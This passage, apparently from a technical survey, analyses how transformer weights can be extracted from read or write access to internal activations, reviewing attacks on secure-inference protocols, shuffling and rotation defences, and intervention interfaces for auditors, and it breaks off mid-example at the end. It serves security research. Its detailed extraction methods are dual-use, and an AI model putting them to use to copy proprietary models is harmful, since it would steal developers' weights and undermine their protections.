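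Routers don't have to spread tokens evenly, and an expert that mainly handles another language may receive none of the tokens in a recording made on English text. No amount of such data would determine its weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, faced a smaller version of this problem in ReLU networks, where a unit that outputs zero gives no information about the weights that multiply its output. They had to combine partial solutions from inputs that activated different units. The observer would likewise need prompts that reach every expert. The interface would also have to show which experts ran and the activations inside each, because the model adds the experts' outputs together before they enter the residual stream.

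A developer might also leave whole blocks out of the interface. If the observer can read the residual stream before and after the missing blocks, they only have to train a substitute for those blocks. If the last blocks are missing, the observer has to use the model's logits or replies as training targets instead of the stream after those blocks.

A more selective defence hides only some of the activations. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* suggests keeping the values at each normalisation secret while still revealing those at GELU and softmax. This would hide either the input or the output of every linear layer in a block, and the paper concludes that recovering the weights would be impossible. That conclusion is too strong, although the defence does rule out ordinary regression. The 3,072 values before GELU are computed from only 768 inputs,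 so apart from the bias they always lie in the 768-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of W₁. Enough readings reveal this subspace, and therefore W₁ up to an unknown 768 × 768 change of basis. Attacks on the output layers of commercial models use the same low-dimensional structure.

### Copies with different weights

Besides reordering hidden units and rotating the stream, one can rescale some weights without changing a model's behaviour, because the change in one matrix cancels the change in another. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the rules for attention. One can double a head's query weights and biases and halve those for its keys, or double the values and halve the output weights that multiply them. Carlini and colleagues note that in ReLU networks one can also scale up a hidden unit and scale down the weights that receive its output. This fails for GELU, because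 GELU(2u) is not 2GELU(u).

The readings determine how much of this freedom remains. An observer who can read h sees the hidden units in the developer's own order, and one who can read the stream sees its coordinates directly. The copy can differ from the original in these ways only where the interface hides a vector, such as the queries and keys behind an attention score, and those differences don't affect behaviour.

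A developer could try to exploit these symmetries by rotating the stream readings before returning them. If the rotation stays the same, the observer recovers a rotated model. RMSNorm doesn't complicate this, as *ARO* (2026) shows, but GPT-2's LayerNorm does. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) notes that even reversing the signs of some coordinates changes the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. An observer who received rotated readings from GPT-2 would first have to account for the mean in the new coordinates.

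A rotation that changes over time causes more trouble, because matrices solved at different times are in different coordinates and don't work together. Long and colleagues use this to protect models that many participants run jointly, each holding only a few layers. At intervals, neighbouring participants multiply their weights by a random invertible matrix and its inverse, which cancel out in the running model. When they combined layers from different times in a model with a billion parameters, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model. Repairing it by further training took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch.

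But someone who can record activations for the same input before and after a change can undo the change. If X and X′ are the two recordings, then X′ = XT, and finding the unknown matrix T is another least-squares problem. Long and colleagues acknowledge this attack and argue that arranging identical inputs would be impractical for their participants. An auditor who chooses their own prompts, however, could repeat some of them.

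### Errors in a running copy

Reading activations also prevents errors in one layer's recovered weights from affecting the other layers. An attacker who sees only the final outputs has to calculate each layer's inputs from the layers already recovered. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable, so they needed an extra step to refine each layer before moving on. An observer who reads the true inputs to every layer can solve for the layers in any order.

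The errors combine once the copy runs on its own. Its first attention step adds a slightly wrong vector to the stream, the feed-forward layer receives that vector and adds its own error, and this continues through all 24 additions in GPT-2. If the errors were equal in size and later layers neither amplified nor reduced them, the total would be √24, or about five, times a single error when they pointed in unrelated directions, and 24 times when they all pointed the same way. Later layers can also amplify an error, particularly in a direction that the recorded inputs hardly covered, where the solved weights may be far from the true ones.

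Long and colleagues showed that small changes to the weights can add up to a large effect. They applied up to 10,000 rounds of transformations that would have left the model's behaviour unchanged in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit precision, predictions barely changed. In 16-bit formats, rounding errors accumulated until the model was unusable, unless the researchers kept a high-precision copy of the weights and rounded from that copy each time.

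So a copy with small errors in every matrix can still be poor. The GPT-2 copy in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* predicted text much worse than the original until it was trained briefly. An observer with recorded activations can instead solve for the layers in order, using the copy's own slightly wrong vectors as inputs and the original's recorded outputs as targets. Each layer then partly corrects the errors of the layers before it, but the resulting weights are no longer the closest match to the original's.

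## Experiments in which activations could only be read

Secure inference offers a direct test of these equations, because several protocols let the client see the inputs and outputs of every linear layer. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which is enough for a linear layer but not for GELU or softmax. According to *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, earlier studies found that nonlinear steps took 75 to 90 per cent of the running time when both sides computed them cryptographically. To save time, the server in these protocols sends the encrypted result of each linear layer to the client, which decrypts it, applies the nonlinear function, encrypts the result and sends it back for the next layer. This makes inference tens of times faster.

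It also gives the client both X and Y for every layer. Security researchers usually analyse such protocols by assuming the client is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the numbers it receives. A semi-honest client can choose its prompts and read the activations but can't alter the activations, so its access to them is read-only.

### Query limits and randomised weights

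*GELU-Net* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a protocol of this kind and described its weakness. (The name stands for "globally encrypted, locally unencrypted", not the GELU function.) The system trains one network on the data of many clients. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² + m weights and biases, and each training example gives the client m equations. Training changes the weights after every example, but the client computes the gradient itself, so the learning rate is the only part of the change it doesn't know. That makes m² + m + 1 unknowns, so the client is one equation short after m + 1 examples and can solve for everything after m + 2.

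The server therefore switches to another client after a randomly chosen number of examples, always fewer than m + 2. For a layer with 300 inputs and outputs, that means at most 301 examples.

The limit rules out a unique solution, but the client still learns how the layer responds to every linear combination of the inputs it has seen. A client that trained on m + 1 examples in one visit would lack only the learning rate and could try common values. Two clients that trained one after the other could pool their records. The server may also return to the same client later. If the model is still training, other clients' updates will have changed the weights by then, but a finished model's weights stay fixed, so the client can combine equations from separate visits.

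*BAYHENN* (Xie, Wu and Sun, 2019) counted the query limit among GELU-Net's drawbacks and randomised the weights instead. Its neural network is Bayesian, so training produces a probability distribution for each weight, with a mean and a variance, rather than a single value. For every request, the server draws several complete sets of weights and runs the network once with each. The client applies the nonlinear functions in all the runs and averages the final predictions. Because the weights differ slightly from run to run, the client's equations are no longer exactly consistent.

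Xie and colleagues argued that solving these noisy equations would be as hard as the learning-with-errors problem, on which cryptographers base encryption schemes. But that problem uses modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock and least squares doesn't work. BAYHENN's client decrypts ordinary decimal numbers, so it can average out the noise. Suppose a weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A client that repeatedly sends the input 1 might read 2.07, 1.94 and 2.11, and the average of 10,000 readings would typically be within about 0.001 of 2.

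The same reasoning applies to a whole matrix. If the server draws W̄ + D, where W̄ contains the means and D is random with mean zero, a token x produces the output xW̄ + xD. The second term is an error in Y that averages to zero, so least squares converges to W̄. The client can also get the variances from the scatter of the readings around the fit, and could then make its own random draws.

*Learning Model with Error* (Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2020) refuted BAYHENN's security claim in theory and in experiments, showing that random weights increased the number of readings an attacker needed but did not make the model unrecoverable. A semi-honest client could recover every parameter of a one-layer BAYHENN network. For a deeper network, the client had to either make more queries or break the protocol to obtain a copy as good as BAYHENN's own approximation of the original network.

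### Undoing the shuffle

Later designers had the server shuffle each activation vector before sending it. GELU acts on each number separately, so the client can apply it to the shuffled vector and the server can then restore the order. Softmax and normalisation also work on shuffled vectors. The server picks a new random order for every query, so a client can't simply stack its readings into X and Y. Each column would mix values from different neurons. A vector of only 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so the designers considered the defence safe.

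In the attack from *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, published in July 2026, the client sends the same prompt repeatedly instead of guessing the order. The server's fixed-point arithmetic includes a rounding step with a small random error in the last binary digit, so the numbers differ slightly between runs. The differences are small enough that the client can match each number in one shuffled vector to its nearest counterpart in another, but they also keep the rows of X from being identical, which makes regression possible. The client uses the order of one query as a reference and never learns the server's original order, which isn't needed for a functionally equivalent copy.

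The researchers tested the attack on GPT-2 small and on Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. At the default precision of 18 binary digits after the point, the matching was nearly perfect. On average, it correctly placed 3,070 of the 3,072 inputs to GPT-2's second feed-forward matrix and 764 of the 768 outputs. At 14 digits, results varied more between runs, and in the worst case the method misplaced about 2.5 per cent of the numbers. These mistakes had little effect because the method confuses only numbers that are close in value.

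Each query supplied one vector for every layer, so the minimum number of queries was the largest input width of any layer. The researchers used 16 times that number to reduce numerical error.

| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Largest layer input | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Queries | 32,768 | 49,152 |
| Perplexity of the original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Perplexity of the copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Perplexity of the copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

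(The paper gives 49,512 queries for GPT-2, but 16 × 3,072 is 49,152.) The researchers estimated that the attack would cost less than a dollar for either model, based on OpenAI's prices for ordinary requests with one-word answers. A secure-inference service would probably charge more because encrypted computation is much more expensive, but even at a hundred times the price, the attack would cost less than $100.

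Most of the recovered weights differed from the originals by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The paper calls this an L1-norm difference, which can mean a sum over the whole matrix, but here it is almost certainly an average per weight. If the errors in a matrix of 2.4 million weights added up to only 0.01, the copy would hardly have performed worse than the original. An average error of 10⁻² is substantial, equal to 20 per cent of a weight of 0.05.

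Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next tokens in a text. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the GPT-2 copy therefore gave the correct token, on average, about 44 per cent of the probability that the original gave it. The Pythia copy gave it about 72 per cent of the probability that its original did. After at most six minutes of fine-tuning (further training on text), the GPT-2 copy's perplexity was within 0.2 per cent of the original's, and the Pythia copy's was within 2 per cent.

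These last results are the strongest evidence that read access can yield a working model, but the paper doesn't specify the text used for fine-tuning. If that text also came from WikiText, fine-tuning may have improved the results partly by adapting the model to that kind of text rather than by repairing the weights. The paper also gives errors only for the matrices inside the blocks. A single repeated prompt contains few of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so it can't reveal most rows of the embedding table at the input. A client could recover the table from the output layer, which reuses it, but the paper gives no error for that step.

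The researchers also tested a protocol that reveals less, in which the server computes the attention products privately and the client sees no queries, keys or values. They recovered the products of the value and output matrices with errors below 0.004 for Pythia and below 0.14 for GPT-2. They attributed the larger error to GPT-2's 12 heads, which make the recovery a regression with 9,216 inputs. They did not recover the query-key products, so they did not obtain a complete copy of the model. The perplexities in the table are for the protocol that reveals more.

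### Why a repeated prompt is a hard case

Repeating one prompt defeats the shuffle but produces poor data for regression. For a rough estimate, suppose a layer has 512 inputs, each about 1 in size, and each changes by about 2⁻¹⁸, or 0.000004, between runs. The part that all the rows share has length √512, or about 23. Dividing that length by the size of the change gives a condition number of about six million.

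The outputs contain rounding errors roughly as large as the changes in the inputs. By the standard error formula, 32,768 queries would then leave an error of about 1/√32,768, or 0.006, in each weight, which is within the range the researchers measured. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the changes probably grow as they pass through the layers and are larger in some directions than in others.

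The results at lower precision fit this explanation. Coarser arithmetic made the shuffled vectors harder to match, but in some layers it made the recovered weights more accurate. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to inputs that varied more from run to run, which improved the conditioning.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* also reports a test of where to cut off the smallest singular values. For one layer of Pythia-70m, the researchers plotted the singular values and tried five cut-offs, from one part in 10⁵ of the largest to one part in 10⁹. Keeping more directions made the recovered weights more accurate up to a point, then less accurate. A cut-off of one part in 10⁷ gave the most accurate weights in most cases, and the researchers used it throughout. They could identify the best cut-off only because they had the true weights.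 A real attacker could instead test cut-offs on a public model, or build copies with different cut-offs and keep the one with the lowest perplexity.

### Reading without the shuffle

An observer who receives activations in their true order does not need to repeat a prompt and can use every token of varied text. The shuffling attack collected one vector per layer from each of its 49,152 queries. A full GPT-2 prompt gives 1,024 vectors per layer, so 48 prompts would supply the same number.

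The rows would also differ far more. Suppose a model runs in bfloat16, the observer has the exact inputs to a layer, and the outputs are between 1 and 2. Rounding then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0023 to each output. If these errors are independent, the standard error formula gives these results for 49,152 tokens.

| Standard deviation of the inputs along a direction | Error in the recovered response along that direction |
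|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 |

Plain reading would therefore be more accurate than the shuffling attack's best results wherever the inputs vary by more than about 0.1, and less accurate than its typical worst results only where they vary by less than about 0.001. The number of directions of a real model's activations in each range has to be measured on varied text. The singular values plotted for Pythia-70m don't give this number, because they describe tiny changes around a single prompt.

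A copy can behave well even if the inputs hardly vary in some directions. For a token x, the variance of the error in each of the copied layer's outputs is

σ²x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ.

Averaged over the N recorded tokens, the expected squared error in an output is exactly σ²d/N, where d is the number of inputs, provided XᵀX has an inverse. This does not depend on the condition number, because the directions in which the inputs barely vary, where the weights are uncertain, contribute little to the outputs. With 16 tokens for each of the d inputs, the typical error in an output is a quarter of the reading error σ. For a model in bfloat16, that is less than the original model's own rounding error at that point.

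This also holds for new text if it resembles the recorded text and N is well above d. It doesn't hold for text of a different kind. Errors in the readings of X would also add a bias that the formula leaves out. The mismatch between recorded and test text probably explains much of the GPT-2 copy's poor perplexity before fine-tuning. The researchers recorded small variations on one prompt, then tested the copy on Wikipedia articles, which are very different from the recorded text. An auditor who recorded a few dozen pages of varied text would have a much easier task.

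### Whether larger models are harder to copy

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* says that extracted weights tend to be less accurate for larger models, a limit it considers common to attacks on neural networks. Its own evidence is two comparisons. Errors were larger in GPT-2 than in Pythia-70m, and generally larger in the second feed-forward matrix, which has the wider input, than in the first.

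Two models with fewer than 125 million parameters each can't establish a trend, particularly when they differ in more than size. The difference in results between the two feed-forward matrices may also have another explanation. GELU maps large negative numbers to nearly zero, so when a hidden unit's input to GELU is strongly negative, the tiny changes between runs almost disappear from its output. The second matrix then receives inputs that barely vary. With a repeated prompt, the same units are negative every time, so more queries wouldn't help much. Varied text would make different units positive at different times.

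When activations can only be read, the formula σ²d/N suggests that width alone gives little protection, because a layer four times as wide needs only four times as many tokens for the same error in its outputs. Each layer also adds its own error. If those errors are unrelated and later layers don't amplify them, a model with 96 blocks would accumulate √8, or about 2.8, times the error of a model with 12. This loss of accuracy is mild, but only a test on a large model could check whether later layers amplify the errors.

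### When a public model supplies the inputs

Sometimes an observer can compute the activations without the developer's help. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin et al., 2021) studied classifiers that a company builds by adding a private final layer to a public language model, called the encoder. Anyone can run the encoder on a text to get the final layer's inputs, and the company's service returns the layer's outputs. When the company had left the encoder unchanged, a small number of ordinary queries was enough to copy the private layer accurately.

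With an encoder of width 768 and three classes, the regression has only 2,307 unknowns, which are the private layer's weights and biases. If the service returns the three scores, 769 suitable texts are enough to determine all the unknowns. If it returns probabilities instead, their logarithms give the differences between the scores, and the classification depends only on those differences.

If the company has also fine-tuned the encoder, the public version gives only approximate inputs, which bias the estimate. In this case, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined the algebra with training on the service's answers. Their attack supports the argument for a single layer but not for the encoder, whose weights were already public.

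An auditor who can read GPT-2's last residual stream and its logits is in the same position as someone attacking a classifier with an unchanged encoder. The output layer has 768 inputs and no bias, so 768 independent tokens determine its matrix, with the factors of the last normalisation merged in. The normalisation leaves one direction of the matrix undetermined, but that direction has no effect on the logits. This single regression recovers about 31 per cent of the model's parameters, including the input embeddings, because GPT-2 uses the same table for both. For a model with separate tables, it would recover only the output layer.

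### Substitutes for whole blocks

The attacks on GELU-Net, BAYHENN and the shuffling defence all depend on activations read from inside the network's blocks or layers. None of those experiments tested an interface that returns only the residual stream between blocks, where the observer has to train a substitute for each block. The closest evidence comes from Long and colleagues, who measured how much training it takes to repair a model made of parts that don't fit together.

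In their scheme, each participant holds a few layers, and the coordinates of the stream between participants keep changing. An attacker who joins repeatedly under new names might eventually collect every layer, but the layers would come from different times and be badly mismatched. When Long and colleagues applied random rotations to a matrix of random numbers, the result had almost no correlation with the original.

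They then took a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's language model with about a billion parameters, whose layers were inconsistent at every boundary, and tried to repair it by training it on web text. They ran the test once with Meta's published weights and once with a model they had trained themselves. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the training needed from scratch. For a copy with rotated layers, reaching 17 took at least 80 per cent, or 16 billion of 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate was close to the usual one for a new model, not the much smaller one for fine-tuning, which suggests that most of the model had to be relearned rather than adjusted.

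Long had set a higher standard for such schemes two years earlier. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) counts a model as unextractable only if extracting a usable version takes more computation than training from scratch. Extraction that takes 60 per cent of that computation doesn't meet this standard, but Long and colleagues argue that even a medium-sized group of attackers couldn't manage it.

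The GPT-2 copy recovered from shuffled activations needed at most six minutes of training, while the mismatched Llama needed billions of tokens. Llama is about ten times larger, which explains only a small part of the difference. The GPT-2 copy's weights were slightly wrong, but each layer produced vectors in a form the next layer could use. In the mismatched Llama, every matrix was correct in its own coordinates, but each layer received vectors in the wrong coordinates.

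Someone who had recorded activations for the same inputs at both times could avoid the retraining. The Llama model has a width of 2,048, so 2,048 independent tokens would determine the matrix that connects two versions of a boundary. The same tokens would work for every boundary where the attacker had both recordings. This would take almost no computation compared with training, but participants in the scheme can't choose which inputs reach them. An attacker could send false activations from an earlier layer, but the protocol could compare each participant's activations with those from other copies of the same layer and expel anyone whose activations looked unusual.

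Unlike these attackers, an auditor has no weights to start from, which makes the task harder. But the auditor chooses the prompts, can repeat them, and receives the stream before and after every block in the same run. The repair experiment's only training signal was the next token of ordinary web text, whereas GPT-2's stream gives 768 target values per token after each of the 12 blocks. The 60 per cent figure is therefore not a lower bound on what an auditor would need.

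Substitutes trained on the same recordings would also avoid the mismatch, since each would learn to produce vectors in the original model's coordinates. If they came close enough to the original blocks, brief training on text might correct the remaining errors, as it did for the GPT-2 copy. But that copy began with weights within about 0.01 of the true ones, and a substitute that fits a block's outputs may have quite different weights. Neither experiment measured how close a substitute for a whole block must be for this training to work.

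## Experiments in which activations could also be changed

In the read-only experiments, the observer had to accept whatever inputs the prompts produced. An observer who can overwrite a layer's input can choose better ones. As in the two-input example, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one row of W, and a vector of zeros gives the bias. Recovering GPT-2's first feed-forward matrix would take 769 such vectors. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so an observer who can overwrite every token's vector could send all 769 in a single full-length prompt.

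This takes about as many tokens as reading alone, but the results are more accurate. Stacked together, the single-1 vectors form the identity matrix, whose condition number is 1, compared with an estimated six million or so for the repeated prompt in the shuffling attack. A bfloat16 layer without a bias outputs the stored weights exactly, with no rounding error, because it multiplies each weight in the row by 1 and adds zeros. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* excludes this kind of interference because a semi-honest client would not attempt it, and states, without testing it, that it would make the attack trivial.

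Some services let the client change activations by design. Zhang and colleagues considered one in which the client runs a public language model, ChatGLM2-6B, on its own machine. The server holds only small matrices, trained on private data, that adjust the model's queries, keys and values. The client computes the inputs to those matrices, so it can send any values. Zhang and colleagues treated extracting the matrices with vectors that contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere as too easy to need an experiment. They proposed adding noise to the outputs and making them wrap around at a fixed number, but they could not guarantee that every model would train successfully with the settings their security proof requires.

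### Learning weights without reading activations

Some secure inference protocols hide the intermediate values even from the client. The client and the server each hold a random-looking number, and the two numbers add up to the activation. The client can still change the activation, because adding 5 to its number adds 5 to the activation.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) uses such shifts to cancel the network's ReLU functions. ReLU would normally replace a hidden value of −3 with 0 and lose the information. If the client adds 10 before ReLU and subtracts 10 afterwards, the result is ReLU(7) − 10 = −3, as if ReLU weren't there. The slides for the conference talk (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, *MUSE*) describe what remains as a linear system, which the client can solve from the logits.

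Running a linear network on ordinary inputs would reveal only the product of all its matrices. Shifting the activations between layers makes it possible to separate the matrices. If the client adds 1 to a single input of the last layer, the logits change by one row of that layer's matrix, even though the client never learns that input's original value.

The attack took 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only a model's ordinary outputs. (The lower figure is 24 in the slides.) According to the slides, it also recovered the weights perfectly, whereas the earlier attack approximated them. Chen and Fan give the number of queries needed as the number of parameters divided by the number of classes, since each query returns one logit per class. They say the attack had been shown to work on models of up to ten layers.

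In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan removed the logits as well, so the client saw only the winning class. Their attack starts from a run in which two classes are tied, so that almost any change in a ReLU's output changes which class wins. If a hidden value is −3, its ReLU output stays at 0 until the client has raised the value by more than 3, so the size of the shift that breaks the tie reveals the value. The client can also use shifts to set all but one of a layer's inputs to zero, which isolates individual weights.

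The test model was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. Recovery took 45.8 queries per parameter on average, with an average relative error of about 0.004 per cent for weights and 0.0007 per cent for biases. The paper's abstract gives looser limits of under 50 queries and under 0.03 per cent. The client uses each hidden unit's position in the network to shift it, so it recovers the weights in their original order. Some constants in the last layer remain unknown because the class label depends only on differences between scores.

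This comes to about 536 million queries for the whole network. At the rate Chen and Fan give for MUSE, logits for ResNet-18's 1,000 classes would reduce the number to about 12,000, though that rate comes from shallower networks. More detailed outputs therefore mean far fewer queries, but revealing only the label did not protect the weights.

Later protocols authenticate the numbers the client sends, so that the server can detect a shift. This takes much more computation and communication. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) reports that MUSE's own secure protocol needs at least 15 times as much of both as a similar system that assumes the client follows the rules. Detection also doesn't help a developer who has allowed an auditor to change activations, because the auditor's shifts are legitimate.

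### What changes in a transformer

MUSE and SEEK attacked convolutional networks for images and assumed that the client could shift hidden values by any amount. Part of the method carries over to GPT-2's feed-forward layers. Adding a large number before GELU and subtracting it afterwards recovers the original value almost as well as it does with ReLU. For example, shifting −3 by 10 gives 7, and GELU(7) − 10 equals −3 to ten decimal places. In bfloat16, however, neighbouring numbers near 7 are about 0.03 apart, so rounding after the shift would lose much of the detail in a small value.

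SEEK's method is harder to transfer to GELU because it depends on ReLU's output being exactly zero for every negative input, and GELU has no perfectly flat region. Chen and Fan suggest that for smooth functions like GELU, an attacker could move the values into the range where the function is almost linear, but they did not test this.

Normalisation limits what an observer who overwrites the residual stream can feed to the next layer. If the observer inserts a vector with one large number and 767 zeros, GPT-2 subtracts the mean and rescales, which leaves about 27.7 in that position and −0.036 in all the others, however large the original number was. The observer therefore can't set the next layer's input to exactly (1, 0, …, 0).

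This hardly matters if they can read the layer's output. Let hᵢ be the output when the large number is in position i. The 768 normalised vectors add up to zero, so the average output, h̄, is the bias. Each output then gives one row of the matrix:

hᵢ − h̄ = 27.7 (wᵢ − w̄),

where wᵢ is row i, with the normalisation factors merged in, and w̄ is the average row. As with readings from ordinary prompts, the average row remains unknown, but a copy doesn't need it. In all the directions that do matter, these inputs are perfectly conditioned.

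Attention normally mixes an inserted vector with the vectors of earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it all of its attention, and the attention step becomes linear. An observer who overwrites that token's vector can recover the sum of the 12 heads' value-output products, but not the individual products. To separate them, the observer would also have to change the attention scores. A large enough score makes a head attend to a single token, and the observer could choose a different token for each head.

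These differences from convolutional networks matter more to an observer who sees only the final outputs. A shift can't cancel normalisation the way it cancels ReLU, because normalisation divides by a number that depends on all 768 values. Adding 10 to one value rescales the other 767, and subtracting 10 afterwards doesn't restore them.

The output layer is still easy to recover. An observer can overwrite the last residual stream with 768 vectors that each contain one large number, then get the output matrix from the logits without reading any activations. Once the observer has that matrix, the 50,257 logits from any later run are more than enough to work out the 768 normalised numbers that produced them. Logits from a language model therefore reveal far more about the last hidden layer than the scores of a ten-class image classifier do. However, a change to activations in an earlier block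 reaches the logits only after passing through every later block.

### Tests on parts of language models

No published experiment appears to recover a complete language model's weights by changing its activations. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, notes that work on secure transformer inference commonly assumes a semi-honest client. This assumption rules out changing activations, which may be one reason for the lack of experiments.

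The closest test is by Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. They worked with individual feed-forward blocks from several small language models, chose the vectors that entered each block, and read only the vectors that came out. Many recent models use this kind of block, which has two input matrices instead of one:

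f = (σ(xW_g) ⊙ xW_u)W_o

Here σ is a smooth function such as GELU, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Like Hasan and Vassilev, Shi and Fu estimated second derivatives from small changes to the input to find weight directions, here in W_g. They then compared the outputs for x and −x to find the lengths and signs of the columns and to fit the other two matrices.

| Model | Part of the block recovered | Median error in its outputs |
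|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six blocks | All 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | Less than 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one block | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 of 2,048 outputs | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one block | All inputs and outputs | 0.49% |

The blocks ran in 64-bit precision for these results, which preserves the tiny differences the method depends on. In four tests at lower precisions, some of them on other models, the median error was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent. None of the four copies matched every stored weight, and neither did the Gemma copy, even in 64-bit precision. After rounding to bfloat16, about 60 per cent of the Gemma copy's larger weights were exactly right.

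The method also needs many queries. For three of the Qwen blocks, the full procedure took about 28.5 million queries each and recovered only an eighth of the outputs. If an observer could also read and overwrite the values inside the block, 1,024 vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere would give both input matrices, and another 3,072 would give the whole output matrix. The total of 4,096 is about 7,000 times fewer. For a feed-forward block, then, being able to read internal values greatly reduces the number of queries needed, even for someone who can already choose the inputs.

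Shi and Fu say that working out a block's response from the whole model's final outputs "remains unsolved". Their experiments therefore don't show that an auditor who can change activations but sees only replies or logits could recover the blocks.

Hasan and Vassilev tested their method on small transformers that classify images, again with direct access to the feed-forward blocks. They note that such access can arise when a service lets users run a block separately, or splits a model between machines. With 8,193 queries to a block 64 numbers wide, they recovered its weight directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for GELU (1 would be a perfect match). When they put the finished copy of the block into the classifier, its top prediction agreed with the original's more than 92 per cent of the time. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made recovery much worse until they adjusted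 the size of their changes to the inputs. Noise is a weaker defence against an observer who can choose the inputs, because larger input changes produce output differences that stand out from the noise.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) also uses single-1 vectors, in an attack on language models whose weights the attacker already holds in scrambled order. A protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, keeps the correct order secret. The attacker sends each single-1 vector through the environment's encryption function to find out where each dimension goes, then repeats this layer by layer. This unlocks the whole model, but it recovers only the order of the weights, not their values.

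### Four kinds of intervention

An interface can allow interventions without letting the observer insert arbitrary vectors. Suppose the observer can read a linear layer's output and change its input, x, in one of four ways: overwriting it, copying in activations from another prompt, adding a vector from the developer's list, or scaling a named feature.

Arbitrary overwriting exposes the whole matrix. Permission to add any vector is just as revealing, even if x is hidden. The observer runs the same prompt with and without an added vector δ and subtracts the outputs:

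(x + δ)W − xW = δW.

If δ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the difference is a row of W. Hugging Face's option to supply vectors in place of GPT-2's token embeddings lets the observer choose the input only to the first block, because each later block receives the output of the one before it.

Copying activations from another prompt is much more restrictive if the interface copies whole vectors. The observer can then insert only vectors that some prompt already produces at that site, so the layer gives the same output as in the original run and the observer learns nothing new about it. Later layers, however, may receive combinations that no ordinary prompt would produce. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) relies on a similar restriction. In its protocol, the client sends the server a hidden state, and a dishonest client could send one that no sequence of tokens produces, possibly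 to learn the weights. The paper proposes a remedy that includes checking that the client is using the token the model last generated.

The restriction fails if the observer can copy individual numbers. In the layer whose matrix has rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), one prompt produces the input (1, 2) and the output (4, 5), and another produces the input (3, 1). Copying only the first number from the second input into the first changes the first input to (3, 2) and its output to (8, 3). The output changes by (4, −2), twice the first row of the matrix. Repeating this for every position would give the whole matrix, even though the observer supplies no numbers of their own.

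When the developer fixes a list of vectors that auditors can add, each vector v lets the auditors learn only vW, the layer's response in that direction. Twenty independent vectors at a site 768 numbers wide would give them the response in 20 of 768 directions. They can measure each response more accurately by choosing the vector's strength, but combining vectors only gives mixtures of responses they already have. With 768 independent vectors, they could learn as much as they could by overwriting activations arbitrarily.

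A named feature is usually a direction in activation space that researchers have linked to a concept, such as a city or a tone of voice. If the feature has strength a in the current vector and direction f, multiplying its strength by s changes the input to

x + (s − 1)af.

The observer can therefore learn fW, but only from prompts where the feature is active, since otherwise a is zero and nothing changes. Each feature reveals one direction, so a catalogue of thousands of features could cover all 768 directions. Some interfaces might also treat a single hidden unit as a feature. Scaling a unit after GELU changes the feed-forward layer's output by a multiple of that unit's row in W₂, so an observer allowed to scale all 3,072 units could recover the entire matrix.

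| Intervention on a layer's input | Does it let the observer choose the input freely? |
|---|---|
| Overwriting it with any vector, or adding any vector | Yes |
| Copying a whole vector from another prompt | No |
| Copying individual numbers from another prompt | In effect, because each copy can isolate one row |
| Adding a vector from a fixed list | Only along the listed directions |
| Scaling a named feature | Only along that feature's direction, and only when it is active |

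If the intervention is on the residual stream instead, normalisation also rescales the rest of the vector, so the output no longer changes by exactly vW or fW. An observer who can read the stream can correct for this by computing the rescaled vector. Keeping the listed vectors secret wouldn't stop that observer, who could recover each one by subtracting the stream before the addition from the stream after it.

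## Evidence from commercial services and hardware

Commercial services have leaked weights without exposing their internal activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output matrices of two language models that OpenAI offered to the public at the time. They had OpenAI's permission, used only the ordinary interface and spent less than $20.

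### What logits reveal about the output layer

The output layer multiplies the last hidden state (the residual stream after the final normalisation) by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width of the model, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose the layer with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3) had a third output, making its rows (2, −1, 1) and (1, 3, 0). The hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 1) would then give the logits

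(4, 5, 1), (7, 0, 3) and (3, 2, 1).

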